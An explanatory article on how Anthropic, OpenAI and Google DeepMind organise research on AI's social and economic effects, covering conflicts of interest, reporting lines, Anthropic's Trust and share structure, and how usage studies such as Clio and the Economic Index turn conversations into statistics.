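# AI companies' research on the social and economic effects of AI: structures, incentives and conflicts of interest

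## What these research units are and where they came from

Several leading AI companies employ people to study how AI affects jobs, institutions and everyday life, in addition to the people who build the models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does most of this work in its Anthropic Institute. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has an Economic Research team and a Strategic Futures team. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a group of economists who study artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do.

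The units developed as universities were losing influence in AI research. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the centre of AI research has moved to private laboratories with privileged access to data, computing power and engineers, and that universities find it increasingly hard to reproduce or contest those laboratories' work. The clearest example is usage data, the records of what people do with an AI product, which normally only the company that runs the product has. Most arguments about the units start from this exclusive access and the fact that the company also earns money from the product.

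### Four kinds of work

Four kinds of work at an AI company bear on the subject.

- Model development is the design and training of the models. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, is a well-known product of it: a language model, meaning a program that learns from an enormous body of text how to produce more.
- Technical safety research covers making models behave as intended and testing them for dangerous abilities. At Anthropic a group called the Frontier Red Team stress-tests models to find the outer limits of what they can do.
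- Impact research is the study of what AI does to people, work, the economy and institutions. In one such study Anthropic ran an automated tool over about 1.5 million exchanges that people had with Claude in a single week of December 2025, looking for ones that might distort a user's picture of reality or judgement of what matters. The most common severe pattern, a potential for what the company calls reality distortion, turned up in roughly 1 conversation in 1,300.
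- Public policy staff put the company's positions to governments, and lobbying is part of the job. In October 2026 a bill on AI regulation that Anthropic had drafted leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, the congressional proposal it resembled, and objected to how much state law it would have overridden.

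The boundaries of these units are loose. When Anthropic set up its Institute in 2026 under co-founder Jack Clark, it put the Frontier Red Team in the same unit as its Societal Impacts and Economic Research teams. Public policy went to a separate team under Sarah Heck, which works on issues where the company already has a position, including export controls, household electricity costs and transparency rules. The Institute also hired Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, to connect its economics work to model training.

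Staff from different teams also work together day to day. *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (Field, 2025), a profile of the Societal Impacts team for The Verge, describes a joint project from late 2024 on how people could misuse Claude in elections. The impact researchers built and ran the tests, and the safety team used the results to decide what to work on first.

### Conflict of interest

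An economist employed by OpenAI to measure ChatGPT's effect on employment has a conflict of interest. Research ethics uses that term more narrowly than ordinary speech, where it sounds like an accusation. The usual reference is a definition that a committee of the US Institute of Medicine adopted in 2009. According to the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, the term covers any situation in which a secondary interest might unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is what the work ought to serve, such as the patient's welfare in a clinic or unbiased findings in a study. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Most of these are legitimate and become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision.

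Under that definition, a conflict of interest exists whether or not the secondary interest has influenced anyone, so the term describes a job without implying anything about the honesty of the person who holds it.

People in this position often reply that they would never let money affect their work. The committee thought this reply missed the point. Outsiders can rarely tell why someone made the many small choices that go into a study, and an inquiry thorough enough to find out would be intrusive and slow. Money may also influence people without their noticing. Some ask critics to judge the results and ignore the salary, but most people who rely on a finding cannot check it, and those who can may do so only after the damage is done. Checking is especially hard in impact research, because readers who doubt a figure from a company's usage data usually cannot get the data.

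*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a study of research on language-processing software, applies the same reasoning to AI. Any academic who also holds a company post has a conflict of interest by definition, whether or not they act on it.

In *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, Bero and Grundy (2016) offer three rules of thumb for distinguishing conflicts of interest from other interests. A conflict of interest can, at least in theory, be removed, as when an investigator sells shares; it pushes research in a consistent direction; and it can reach far beyond one person, because a sponsor's money amplifies some findings across a whole field. A researcher's shares in an AI company fit all three. A conviction that AI will transform the economy does not, because nobody can sell it and it may lead one economist to forecast mass unemployment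 and another to forecast a boom.

Some people think that commitment to a subject biases experts more than money does. In a smoker's lawsuit against Imperial Tobacco in Scotland, the judge ruled in 2005 that the company's well-paid experts were less biased than the other side's unpaid experts, who had devoted their careers to the subject. Bero and Grundy think this view confuses commitments with conflicts of interest. They argue that if every commitment counts as a conflict, conflicts look unavoidable and nobody has a reason to manage the financial ones.

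Field reports that annual pay in the AI industry is often hundreds of thousands of dollars, with stock options potentially worth millions. Field also found that many employees have earned so much that they choose a job for its mission, and Esin Durmus, a researcher on the Societal Impacts team, said that a healthy culture and a good purpose come before money. That may well be true, and it would reduce the influence of pay, but it would not remove the conflict, because wanting the company to succeed is also a secondary interest when the task is to report what its product does.

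The companies themselves serve more than one interest. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, describes a public benefit corporation. This legal form obliges the company to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects, and a stated public purpose, which is more than an ordinary company owes the public. But a duty to balance interests is weaker than a duty to put one of them first, which researchers are expected to do under the medical definition.

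### Four kinds of separation

One remedy is to separate the researchers from those who gain or lose by the findings, which can be done in four ways. A unit may have its own staff, who do not also build, sell or lobby for the product. The managers who set its tasks and decide its promotions may not answer to the executives responsible for sales. Its budget may be protected from anyone who dislikes a result. Or it may have the right to publish papers without the company being able to change, delay or stop them.

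A unit can have any of these without the others. International lenders such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) employ evaluators to judge their own operations, and have thought about the problem for longer than AI companies have. The evaluators are on the payroll of the institution they examine, but the IMF Independent Evaluation Office explains that independence requires them to stay outside the management structure and not report to the head of the organisation. They answer, loosely, to the board. *The IMF and the Learning Organization*, from the same office, sets out four safeguards that the lenders' evaluation offices have agreed on, beginning with freedom from control or influence by the people responsible for the activity under review. A more detailed checklist from the Evaluation Cooperation Group, where those offices meet, covers promotion on merit, access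 to the institution's staff, records and project sites, and a record of "uncompromising reports".

An outside contractor shows the reverse pattern. It has its own staff and managers, but relying on the client for income can undermine the independence this gives it. BetterEvaluation, a reference site for evaluators, points out that a contractor may soften a report for fear of losing the next contract.

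Research units at AI companies are also independent in some ways but not others. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team has had its own staff, and according to Field, executives rarely assign its projects. But the company must approve the team's work, and its leader, Deep Ganguli, meets the chief science officer monthly. In October 2024, a group of economists at OpenAI changed reporting lines but remained OpenAI employees. Readers therefore learn little from the word "independent" in a company's announcement unless the company specifies which of the four kinds of independence it means.

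### Origins

When Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, it promised an ethics board. The board first met in early 2016 and kept its members and agenda secret, according to Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* (2017). On 3 October 2017, DeepMind launched an early example of these research units, DeepMind Ethics & Society, which was public and separate from the board. *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017) gives the unit two aims: helping engineers apply ethics in their work, and helping the public foresee and steer the effects of AI. AI Business' *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group* (2017) reports that the unit took 18 months to prepare and was planned to have about 25 people within a year. Full-time employees were to work alongside independent outside Fellows.

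The unit also had five principles, which TechCentral.ie's *Google’s DeepMind launches ethics unit* (2017) listed. One was openness, including about funding. A unit can keep this promise by disclosing where its money comes from, even if it has no budget of its own. DeepMind already had a technical safety team (DeepMind, 2017), so from the start it treated the social effects of AI as a separate subject that needed different people.

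In the same period, Google's Ethical AI team, part of its research division, studied bias and other harms of machine-learning systems. Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru led the team together until Gebru's disputed departure in December 2020.

At OpenAI, impact research began as policy research. Jack Clark was OpenAI's policy director before he helped found Anthropic, and Miles Brundage, who joined in 2018, worked on methods of safety testing and on national and international governance of AI. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, describes how the scope of this work narrowed. OpenAI hired senior people from government and politics, including Anna Makanju and Chris Lehane, to run its dealings with officials. Brundage's team was left with one question, how to prepare for AGI, though it kept a small economics group. Brundage announced his resignation in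 October 2024, writing that OpenAI had placed increasingly tight limits on what he could publish. OpenAI's spokesperson wished him well in independent work and expressed confidence that he would improve policymaking.

Anthropic's Societal Impacts team started with one person, Ganguli. He was research director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI when the GPT-3 paper appeared, and it alarmed him that the models' performance showed no sign of levelling off as they grew. Clark then recruited him to Anthropic, which had no product yet. Durmus joined in February 2023, a month before the release of Claude, and her first paper there was about whose opinions a chatbot reflects when people around the world ask it about social questions.

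Before the release, the researchers had tested models and guessed how people would use them. Soon afterward they had millions of users but could see almost nothing of what those users did. They built Clio to address this. It sorts conversations into clusters by topic, such as app development or dream interpretation, and shows staff the patterns instead of individual chats. Much of the team's later research depends on Clio. The team stayed small, with nine members in December 2025 at a company of more than 2,000.

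AI companies began hiring economists in earnest in 2024. On 22 October OpenAI (2024) named its first chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, a Duke University professor who had coordinated semiconductor policy in the Biden White House. He was to study growth, job creation, the long-run labour market and the economic effects of building AI infrastructure. Brundage's resignation became public a day later, and his economics group moved to Chatterji while OpenAI broke up the rest of the team. Anthropic also took up economic research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, messaged Ganguli to suggest a study of AI's economic effects, unaware that Ganguli's team was already discussing one. This led to the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude across countries and US states. In 2026 Anthropic brought in Anton Korinek, on leave from his economics chair at the University of Virginia,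 to study how far AI could change the nature of economic activity.

### Why companies pay for this work

These units exist partly because government officials who have to plan for AI want evidence about jobs and growth. OpenAI said it hoped Chatterji's research would inform them. Ganguli said he publishes what he calls "inconvenient truths" partly to build trust among policymakers.

The research is also useful to the companies themselves. Anthropic says on its *Societal Impacts* page that it uses the findings to improve its models and products. Using its Clio tool, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts that were writing spam with Claude and that its filters had missed. It then tightened its detection and made Clio part of its safety monitoring. OpenAI expected its chief economist to help it serve developers and businesses better.

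Ganguli persuaded two recruits, Saffron Huang and Kunal Handa, to turn down graduate study at MIT by pointing out that they could do the same research at Anthropic with help from engineers, designers and product managers. They worried most about whether they would be as free as academics to publish bad news. He told them that, in his experience so far, they would be.

Reputation also matters, though companies mention it less. IndustryWeek's *Alphabet's DeepMind Forms Ethics Unit for Artificial Intelligence* (2017) presented the DeepMind unit as the technology sector's latest effort to calm fears that AI could slip out of human control. Field credits the Societal Impacts team with doing perhaps more than any other team to build Anthropic's reputation as the "safe" AI company. The benefit is limited because people often dismiss warnings from inside the industry as hype, which is partly why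 Brundage left OpenAI.

Founders' convictions are the hardest motive to measure. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly, and the company now predicts dramatic advances in AI within two years, which would make it urgent to study AI's effects. DeepMind's ethics board was created when few buyers of AI products were asking for one.

Almost all the evidence on motives comes from the companies and their employees, and it cannot show which motive matters most. The motives do give companies different reasons to publish or withhold an unwelcome finding. A company that wants to improve its product can use a result without publishing it. Concern for reputation favours publishing good news, at least in the short run. A company acting from conviction has a reason to publish bad news too, as does one that wants governments to trust it, provided that officials would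 notice if bad news were withheld.

Defenders of the units argue that only people inside a company can see enough of the technology and its use to warn everyone else in time, or as Anthropic puts it, to surface "what only a frontier lab can see". Critics argue that research controlled by a company ends up serving the company, and *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) contends that most findings of harm from technology stay hidden as trade secrets. Others object to putting research on social effects in a separate unit. They argue that it belongs with the people who build the models, who can too easily ignore it when it comes from another department.

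## How the leading AI companies arrange them now

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google place their impact researchers in different parts of the company. Anthropic's researchers have their own division under a co-founder, separate from the policy staff. As of December 2025, OpenAI's economists worked for the executive in charge of government relations. A newer OpenAI team writes both research and policy proposals. Google DeepMind's AGI economists belong to a group under one of the laboratory's founding scientists.

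Where a research unit sits in a company affects who can put pressure on it. A manager who controls budgets and promotions can discourage a line of work without forbidding a paper, and has an extra reason to do so if the job also involves winning over legislators.

### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic announced the Institute on 11 March 2026, and Jack Clark took the new title of Head of Public Benefit. The Institute combined three existing research teams, about 30 people in all, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. Anthropic described the staff as a mix of machine-learning engineers, economists and social scientists, and planned to add more teams. Matt Botvinick, a former senior director of research at Google DeepMind, joined to lead work on AI and the rule of law. Another team was to forecast AI progress, and a small group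 of analysts was to connect the strands of research and present them to the public.

Having the Frontier Red Team in the same unit as the economists makes sense. Anton Korinek's project on how AI could change economic activity depends on assumptions about what future models will be able to do, and the Red Team tests the limits of current ones. But the Red Team does technical safety research, so fewer than 30 people were studying jobs and institutions when the Institute opened.

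A week after the launch, Anthropic published a study in which nearly 81,000 Claude users described how they use AI, what they hope it will make possible and what they fear it might do. Anthropic calls it the largest and most multilingual qualitative study of its kind. Few outside researchers could recruit so many people so easily. But everyone in the sample had already chosen to use Claude, so the study provides little evidence about people who avoid AI or who lost work to it without ever using it.

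Anthropic promised that the Institute would report candidly on what it learned. It also said that the Institute would talk to workers and industries facing displacement, and that what it heard would influence both the research and the company's decisions. Anthropic did not explain in the launch announcement who could delay or stop a paper, or whom Clark answers to. Clark told The Verge that he had "no concerns" about research funding, according to The Decoder. As a co-founder, he is in a good position to make that prediction, but it protects the research less than a budget that nobody else could cut.

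In August 2026 Anthropic hired Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, as its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy, international engagement and relations with governments. He reports to Daniela Amodei, the company's president, according to Dastin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether Sarah Heck, who had run the Public Policy team since March, would now work under Cuéllar, though the scope of his job suggests she would. It did not mention the Institute either, so research and lobbying probably still have separate heads.

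How separate the researchers and the lobbyists are depends on who manages Clark. If he also reports to Daniela Amodei, she oversees both groups. If he reports to her brother Dario, the chief executive, then Dario is the lowest-ranking executive over both.

Cuéllar's job shows why the separation could matter. He has to find common ground with the Trump administration, which had temporarily barred Anthropic from selling its two strongest models to foreigners. The Pentagon had also blacklisted the company's technology after a dispute over military uses. Anyone in his position would care how officials in Washington reacted to a paper on job losses.

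### Anthropic's legal form and its Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests with other interests, including the company's public purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Because the directors decide how to strike this balance, it matters a lot who chooses them.

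A body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors, and can remove them, through a special class of stock, Class T, that earns no money. Anthropic designed the Trust for five trustees and gave it this power in stages, as time passed and the company raised more money. The trustees own no shares, take no part of the profits and are paid only for their time. Sitting trustees select new ones "in consultation with the company", as Anthropic put it when Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026.

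Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists four trustees as of October:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Bernanke
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist and former dean of science

The fifth seat was empty because Cuéllar, a trustee since January, had given it up to become head of global affairs. His move shows that a trustee who owns no shares can still have a secondary interest, because they may later want a job at the company. It is not evidence that he did anything improper as a trustee.

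The Trust was also entitled to elect four of the board's seven directors, but in early October, before Anthropic sold shares to the public, it had filled only three of those seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists who elected each director. The Trust elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, holders of common stock elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi. If the Trust's directors had disagreed with the stockholders' directors, the vote would have been three to three, and the chief executive could have broken the tie. The agreement that governs the Trust is not public, so outsiders could not tell how stockholders might dissolve the Trust.

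Anthropic then gave its founders a special vote as part of the share sale. Under its 26 October registration statement, a company belonging to the seven co-founders receives a single Class F share. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders, together with the employees, can overrule the Trust. He thinks the founders will largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and the Trust will run it after that. He also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body, but not one built for AI safety.

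Clark, who heads the Institute, is one of the seven founders and so is among the people who control the ordinary stockholder vote. Other executives would find it hard to push him aside, which may protect his researchers. But he also shares responsibility for the company whose effects they study.

The Trust could help a researcher with an unwelcome finding only indirectly. Trustees elect the directors, who oversee the chief executive, who oversees the managers running the research. Replacing a director is a drastic way to settle a dispute over a paper. The trustees also advise the board and management, particularly on AI's risks and social effects, and Anthropic said that Bernanke would contribute to its economic research. If he heard that managers had suppressed a result, an adviser of his standing might well be able to object. But Anthropic's descriptions of the Trust do not mention hearing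 researchers' complaints or releasing papers that managers have blocked.

The board is not wholly separate from management. Because the Trust controls most of the seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of its usual rules, including the requirement for an independent nominating and governance committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. The Trust elected both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Liddell.

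Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. A study by the Institute could now affect the share price, but the direction is hard to predict, because evidence that Claude replaces office workers might alarm legislators and please investors.

Anthropic reports on its public purpose once a year. In its first Public Benefit Report, Anthropic (2026) assesses its own progress under five headings, which range from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits with everyone, and the trustees add a closing commentary. Daniela Amodei's foreword uses the survey of 81,000 users to illustrate how AI helps individuals, such as a worker in Colombia who had time to cook with their mother. The survey also asked about fears, which fall outside the scope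 of a passage on benefits. Executives can use sound research selectively in this way without changing it.

Anthropic has also committed 5% of its shares to a new fund for public purposes, subject to stockholders' approval, according to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. The fund could make large donations or pay people directly, and Anthropic says it might help workers whose jobs AI has disrupted, for example. Anthropic wholly owns the fund but has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

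In the same announcement, Anthropic explains that it keeps most of its work for the public inside the company because that work also has commercial value. Its examples are safety research, biomedical research and discounts for nonprofits. The reasoning applies equally to impact research, since the company uses the findings to improve Claude.

### OpenAI's two teams

Ronnie Chatterji still leads economic research at OpenAI as chief economist. According to press reports in December 2025, he answered to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, whose department handles the company's relations with governments, though that may have changed since. OpenAI's website lists its 2026 economic reports under "Global Affairs", the same heading under which it announced Chatterji's appointment in October 2024. The heading fits the reported arrangement but is weak evidence of who controls the research.

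There is a reasonable case for putting economists there. OpenAI hired Chatterji partly to inform officials who have to plan for AI, and the global affairs staff talk to those officials. He also discusses other people's research in public. OpenAI's *AI and the Next Development Leap* (2026) advertised an August 2026 event at which he was due to interview the Columbia University economist Daniel Björkegren about AI in poorer countries, including a study of teachers in Sierra Leone who used a chatbot on WhatsApp. The drawback is that Lehane also has to argue for OpenAI's positions, and an economist who works for him could make that harder by writing a paper that predicts heavy job losses.

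The Strategic Futures team is newer and has a different manager. Dean Ball joined OpenAI in July 2026 to lead it. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) describes him as a frequent critic of both the industry and the government who helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy. Ball wrote in *That Untravell'd World*, a post on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that the team is small and reports to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. It covers catastrophic risk, AI that improves itself, effects on the labour market, and relations between AI companies, governments and society.

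Strategic Futures' work includes drafting proposals for legislation and helping to decide how OpenAI governs itself. Ball said the group would work closely with technical staff, lawyers, senior executives, the Preparedness team and policy staff from Global Affairs. Anthropic has one group to study AI's effects and another to argue for the company's policies, while Strategic Futures does some of both. This may make it easier for its members to turn research into policy, but harder for readers to tell whether they are reading research or advocacy.

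The team's main subject is the concentration of power. Ball (2026) argues in the first post on the team's blog, *Introducing Intelligence Age*, that rulers have always needed large numbers of people to serve as soldiers, staff the bureaucracy and pay taxes, and that this need gave ordinary people bargaining power even where they had few formal rights. In Ball's view, if machines can do the fighting and the paperwork, and data centres can supply the revenue, rulers may no longer need most people's cooperation. Elections could then continue while voters lost their real influence.

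Ball wants no person, company or small group to be able to dominate the rest. He does not conclude that power should be as dispersed as possible, because a world in which any malicious person could easily harm millions would also be out of balance. He would keep collective controls on AI as narrow as possible and make high-stakes actions by AI systems traceable to a responsible person or organisation.

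Ball writes that no single company or oligopoly should control the economy, which is awkward for his employer, OpenAI, because it could one day apply to the company. His argument that controls should be narrow is convenient for a company facing regulation. Ball could hold both views sincerely, so they don't show whether OpenAI influenced the post.

The blog's posts give their authors' views, not OpenAI's. This lets staff disagree with the company in public, at least in principle, and lets the company disown what they write. This does not establish whether anyone at OpenAI reviews a post before it appears.

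Ball has a clearer promise for his own newsletter, social media account and forthcoming book. Nobody at OpenAI may approve or edit them in advance, and he wrote that he could not have taken the job otherwise. He accepts limits on discussing lawsuits, future products and other confidential plans. The promise does not cover the team's research. He also expects few stark disagreements because he and OpenAI's leaders share many aims, which makes the promise less risky for the company.

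### Google and Microsoft

Google DeepMind made the economist Alex Imas its director of AGI economics in May 2026. He works in DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg's group. Google, the parent company, has a separate AI and Economy programme, so research on jobs described as "Google's" could come from either.

Imas works with colleagues who study the technology itself, which is close to what critics of separate social-research departments ask for. This arrangement should also keep him at some distance from Google's lobbyists. But an economist in a group devoted to AGI could find it awkward to conclude that AGI is far off or would change the economy slowly.

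Microsoft has an AI Economy Institute and groups that work on responsible AI, a common industry term for efforts to make AI products fair, safe and accountable. Those groups' work overlaps only partly with impact research, since much of it concerns how products behave rather than how they affect people and workplaces. The table below covers only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The omission of Microsoft, Meta and xAI is not a judgment on how well they arrange such work.

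### The units side by side

| Unit | Head | Head answers to | Does that executive also run lobbying? | Stated publication rights | Access to usage data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Institute | Jack Clark | Not disclosed at launch | Unclear; the policy chief answers to Daniela Amodei | Promise to report candidly; the company approves the Societal Impacts team's work | Yes, including through Clio |
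| OpenAI Economic Research | Ronnie Chatterji | Chris Lehane, as of December 2025 | Yes | Unclear | Yes, to ChatGPT data |
| OpenAI Strategic Futures | Dean Ball | Jason Kwon | Unclear; the team itself drafts proposals for legislation | Blog posts give authors' views; no advance approval of Ball's personal writing | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind AGI economics | Alex Imas | Shane Legg | No, Legg is a scientist | Unclear | Unclear |

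"Unclear" means only that the question is open. A company may have a good rule that it has not publicised.

The companies differ most in how close the researchers are to the lobbyists, and look more alike in who has the final say. Every research head whose manager is known reports to an executive or senior scientist of the company, and no head is known to report to the board. The IMF's evaluators, by contrast, work outside its management structure. Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangements for overseeing the company as a whole, but they start at the board, several levels above the researchers.

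The publication column is the weakest part of the table. The strongest written assurance in the table covers only one manager's newsletter. Anthropic's promise of candour describes how it intends to behave, and OpenAI's disclaimer identifies whose opinions a post contains. Neither gives a researcher the right to publish a finding over the company's objection.

### What an organisation chart leaves out

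In mid-2024, Miles Brundage led a team at OpenAI that included a small economics group. When he left, he complained about limits on publishing, which an organization chart would not show. Publication review depends on who reads a draft, what they may ask the author to change and how long they may take, and a company can tighten all of these without moving anyone to a new department.

Good informal practices are equally hard to see. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team picks most of its own projects, and that freedom probably matters more to its researchers than their place on the organizational chart. But a practice like this can fade without an announcement, especially when a company grows quickly or goes public.

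Organization charts also don't show the studies that nobody proposes. A researcher who expects trouble over a question about layoffs may choose one about productivity instead, without any manager intervening. This might happen under Lehane, Legg or Clark, or at a university that depends on an AI company's grants.

Finally, these structures change. Between March and November 2026, Anthropic created the Institute, appointed a new policy chief from its own trustees, gave its founders a controlling vote and sold shares to the public. OpenAI added Strategic Futures in the same period. Researchers whose independence depends on a sympathetic boss can lose that independence in a reorganisation, as Brundage's economists might have when OpenAI moved them under a new chief in 2024.

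## The case for studying AI's effects from inside the company

Defenders of the research units think that without researchers inside the companies, the public would learn about AI's effects on society late or never.

Anthropic makes the argument most directly. It says its Institute has a "unique vantage point", with access to "information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess", and promises to use that access fully. This information includes records of how people use the models, the results of internal tests, and the behaviour of models the company has trained but not released.

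Researchers inside an AI company can study a model before its release, which matters because a careful study may take years. An outside economist has to wait until the model goes on sale. Anthropic took two years to release its first commercial model and three more to build models that can find severe security flaws and do a wide range of real work. At that pace, most people could have moved on to a different model before an outside study appeared. The case for inside research is strongest for AI that speeds up its own development. Anthropic asks who in the world should know if that begins, and employees of the company where it happened would almost certainly know first.

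The same reasoning applies to jobs. In the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) said it tries to understand AI's economic effects early so that researchers and policymakers have "adequate time to prepare". OpenAI's case relies more on scale. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users when OpenAI published its September 2025 study of them, which it called the most comprehensive study of actual consumer use. DeepMind made a milder case in 2017 with an ethics unit meant to help the public foresee AI's effects, an aim that does not depend on exclusive access.

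Some evidence suggests that people without this access get a distorted picture of ordinary use. Outside researchers often use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that users agreed to share. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) compared it with a million conversations with Claude. WildChat contained many requests to write prompts for image generators, and another public collection had more people testing the models' abilities and limits.

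Companionship is another example. Zao-Sanders (2025) collected posts and articles by hand from sites such as Reddit and Quora, and estimated that therapy and companionship were the most common use of generative AI. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. Their figure is a more credible estimate of the share of use, since people probably post about a moving conversation more often than about getting help with an email. It is also convenient for OpenAI. But consumers sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 1.9% would still be about 50 million.

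### How a conversation becomes a statistic

Reading millions of private chats would be intrusive and impossibly slow. Anthropic's tool Clio, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights, has AI models do the reading instead. Tamkin and colleagues describe the process, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Staff draw a random sample of conversations. The early studies used free and individual paid accounts and left out business customers.
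2. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user brought. Its instructions tell it to omit private details.
3. Software converts the answers into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, and groups the answers whose numbers are close together.
4. The system discards any group that has too few conversations or comes from too few accounts.
5. A model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining group, again with instructions to leave out private details.
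6. Another model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

Researchers see only the groups that remain. To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated almost 20,000 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing, though artificial chats are probably tidier than real ones. In a check on 5,000 real conversations, no private information reached the final summaries. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so the company can easily afford to repeat it.

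Clio combines several imperfect privacy safeguards rather than offering a mathematical guarantee, because such guarantees are hard to apply to written summaries.

### One result, step by step

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), the first Economic Index paper, found that about 36% of occupations used AI for at least a quarter of their tasks. The estimate is based on a million conversations that people had with Claude in December 2024 and January 2025.

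The list of tasks came from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations through nearly 20,000 short task statements. Because the list is so long, the researchers arranged it as a tree. For each conversation, Claude started at the broad branches and worked down to the single task that fitted best.

Suppose someone asks for a leaflet explaining exercises to do after a knee operation. Claude might match the conversation to a physical therapist's task of educating patients. A task counts as having AI use only if at least 15 conversations, from at least five accounts, match it. A quarter of physical therapists' tasks met this threshold, including some in research and patient education but not hands-on treatment. That was just enough to place physical therapists among the 36% of occupations with AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks. Only about 4% of occupations had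 AI use in at least three quarters of their tasks.

The 36% is easy to overinterpret. Handa and colleagues warn that a conversation can match an occupation without the user working in it, and the person who wanted the leaflet may have been a patient. The threshold of fifteen conversations is also only 0.0015% of a million. It exists to protect privacy and has no economic meaning. With a sample of two million conversations, more tasks would probably have passed it and the 36% would have risen, even if people worked in the same way.

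The researchers measured how many of an occupation's tasks resemble something people use Claude for. That is still useful for seeing where AI might spread next, and nobody could have measured it without access to the conversations.

### How OpenAI's study differed

Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. They left out business accounts, deleted chats, logged-out users, users who gave their age as under 18, and people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training. Software removed personal details. A model then assigned each message to preset categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context, without any researcher reading the messages.

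Preset categories protect privacy better than written summaries, because a label such as "translation" reveals very little about anyone. But they are worse for finding things nobody thought to look for. Clio can form a new group for them, whereas OpenAI's method would put them under the nearest label or "other".

OpenAI also knew more about who its users were. Chatterji and colleagues used publicly available information about the jobs and education of about 130,000 users. An outside vendor handled this data in a "clean room", a secure system that let researchers run approved calculations without seeing individual records and gave no results for groups of fewer than 100 people. OpenAI's team could therefore compare people in different occupations directly, without having to infer occupations from tasks as Handa's team did.

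Programming accounted for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages but, by the OpenAI team's estimate, 33% of work-related conversations with Claude. Part of the gap arises because the Claude figure excludes conversations unrelated to work. But even among work-related ChatGPT messages, technical help of every kind made up only about 10%. Chatterji and colleagues think the two products attract different users. Each company has exclusive access to data on its own customers, so neither can measure AI use as a whole.

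### What usage data cannot show

OpenAI's records don't show when a copywriter who has never used ChatGPT loses clients to it. Both studies also left out business customers, which is a serious gap in research about work because a company that hands part of a department's work to AI will probably do it through a business account. Anthropic (2026) later narrowed this gap in the June edition of its Index by including traffic from customers who connect their own software directly to its models.

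People also move between products. Technical help fell from 12% of ChatGPT use to about 5% in a year. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to specialised coding tools and other software that runs on the same models. Someone who saw only the ChatGPT figures might conclude that programmers were losing interest in AI.

The records seldom show whether AI did a task well. Handa and colleagues could not tell whether people used Claude's answers, corrected them or threw them away. Anthropic later added a measure of success, but it relies on Claude's own assessment of each conversation, and a model that missed an error while writing an answer may well miss it again while grading.

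The wording of the questions can also produce false results. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of a question about each user's attitude to running. If the model has to answer for every conversation, it may label someone who wanted book recommendations as disliking running. To protect users, nobody reads the underlying chats, so the researchers may never notice the mistake.

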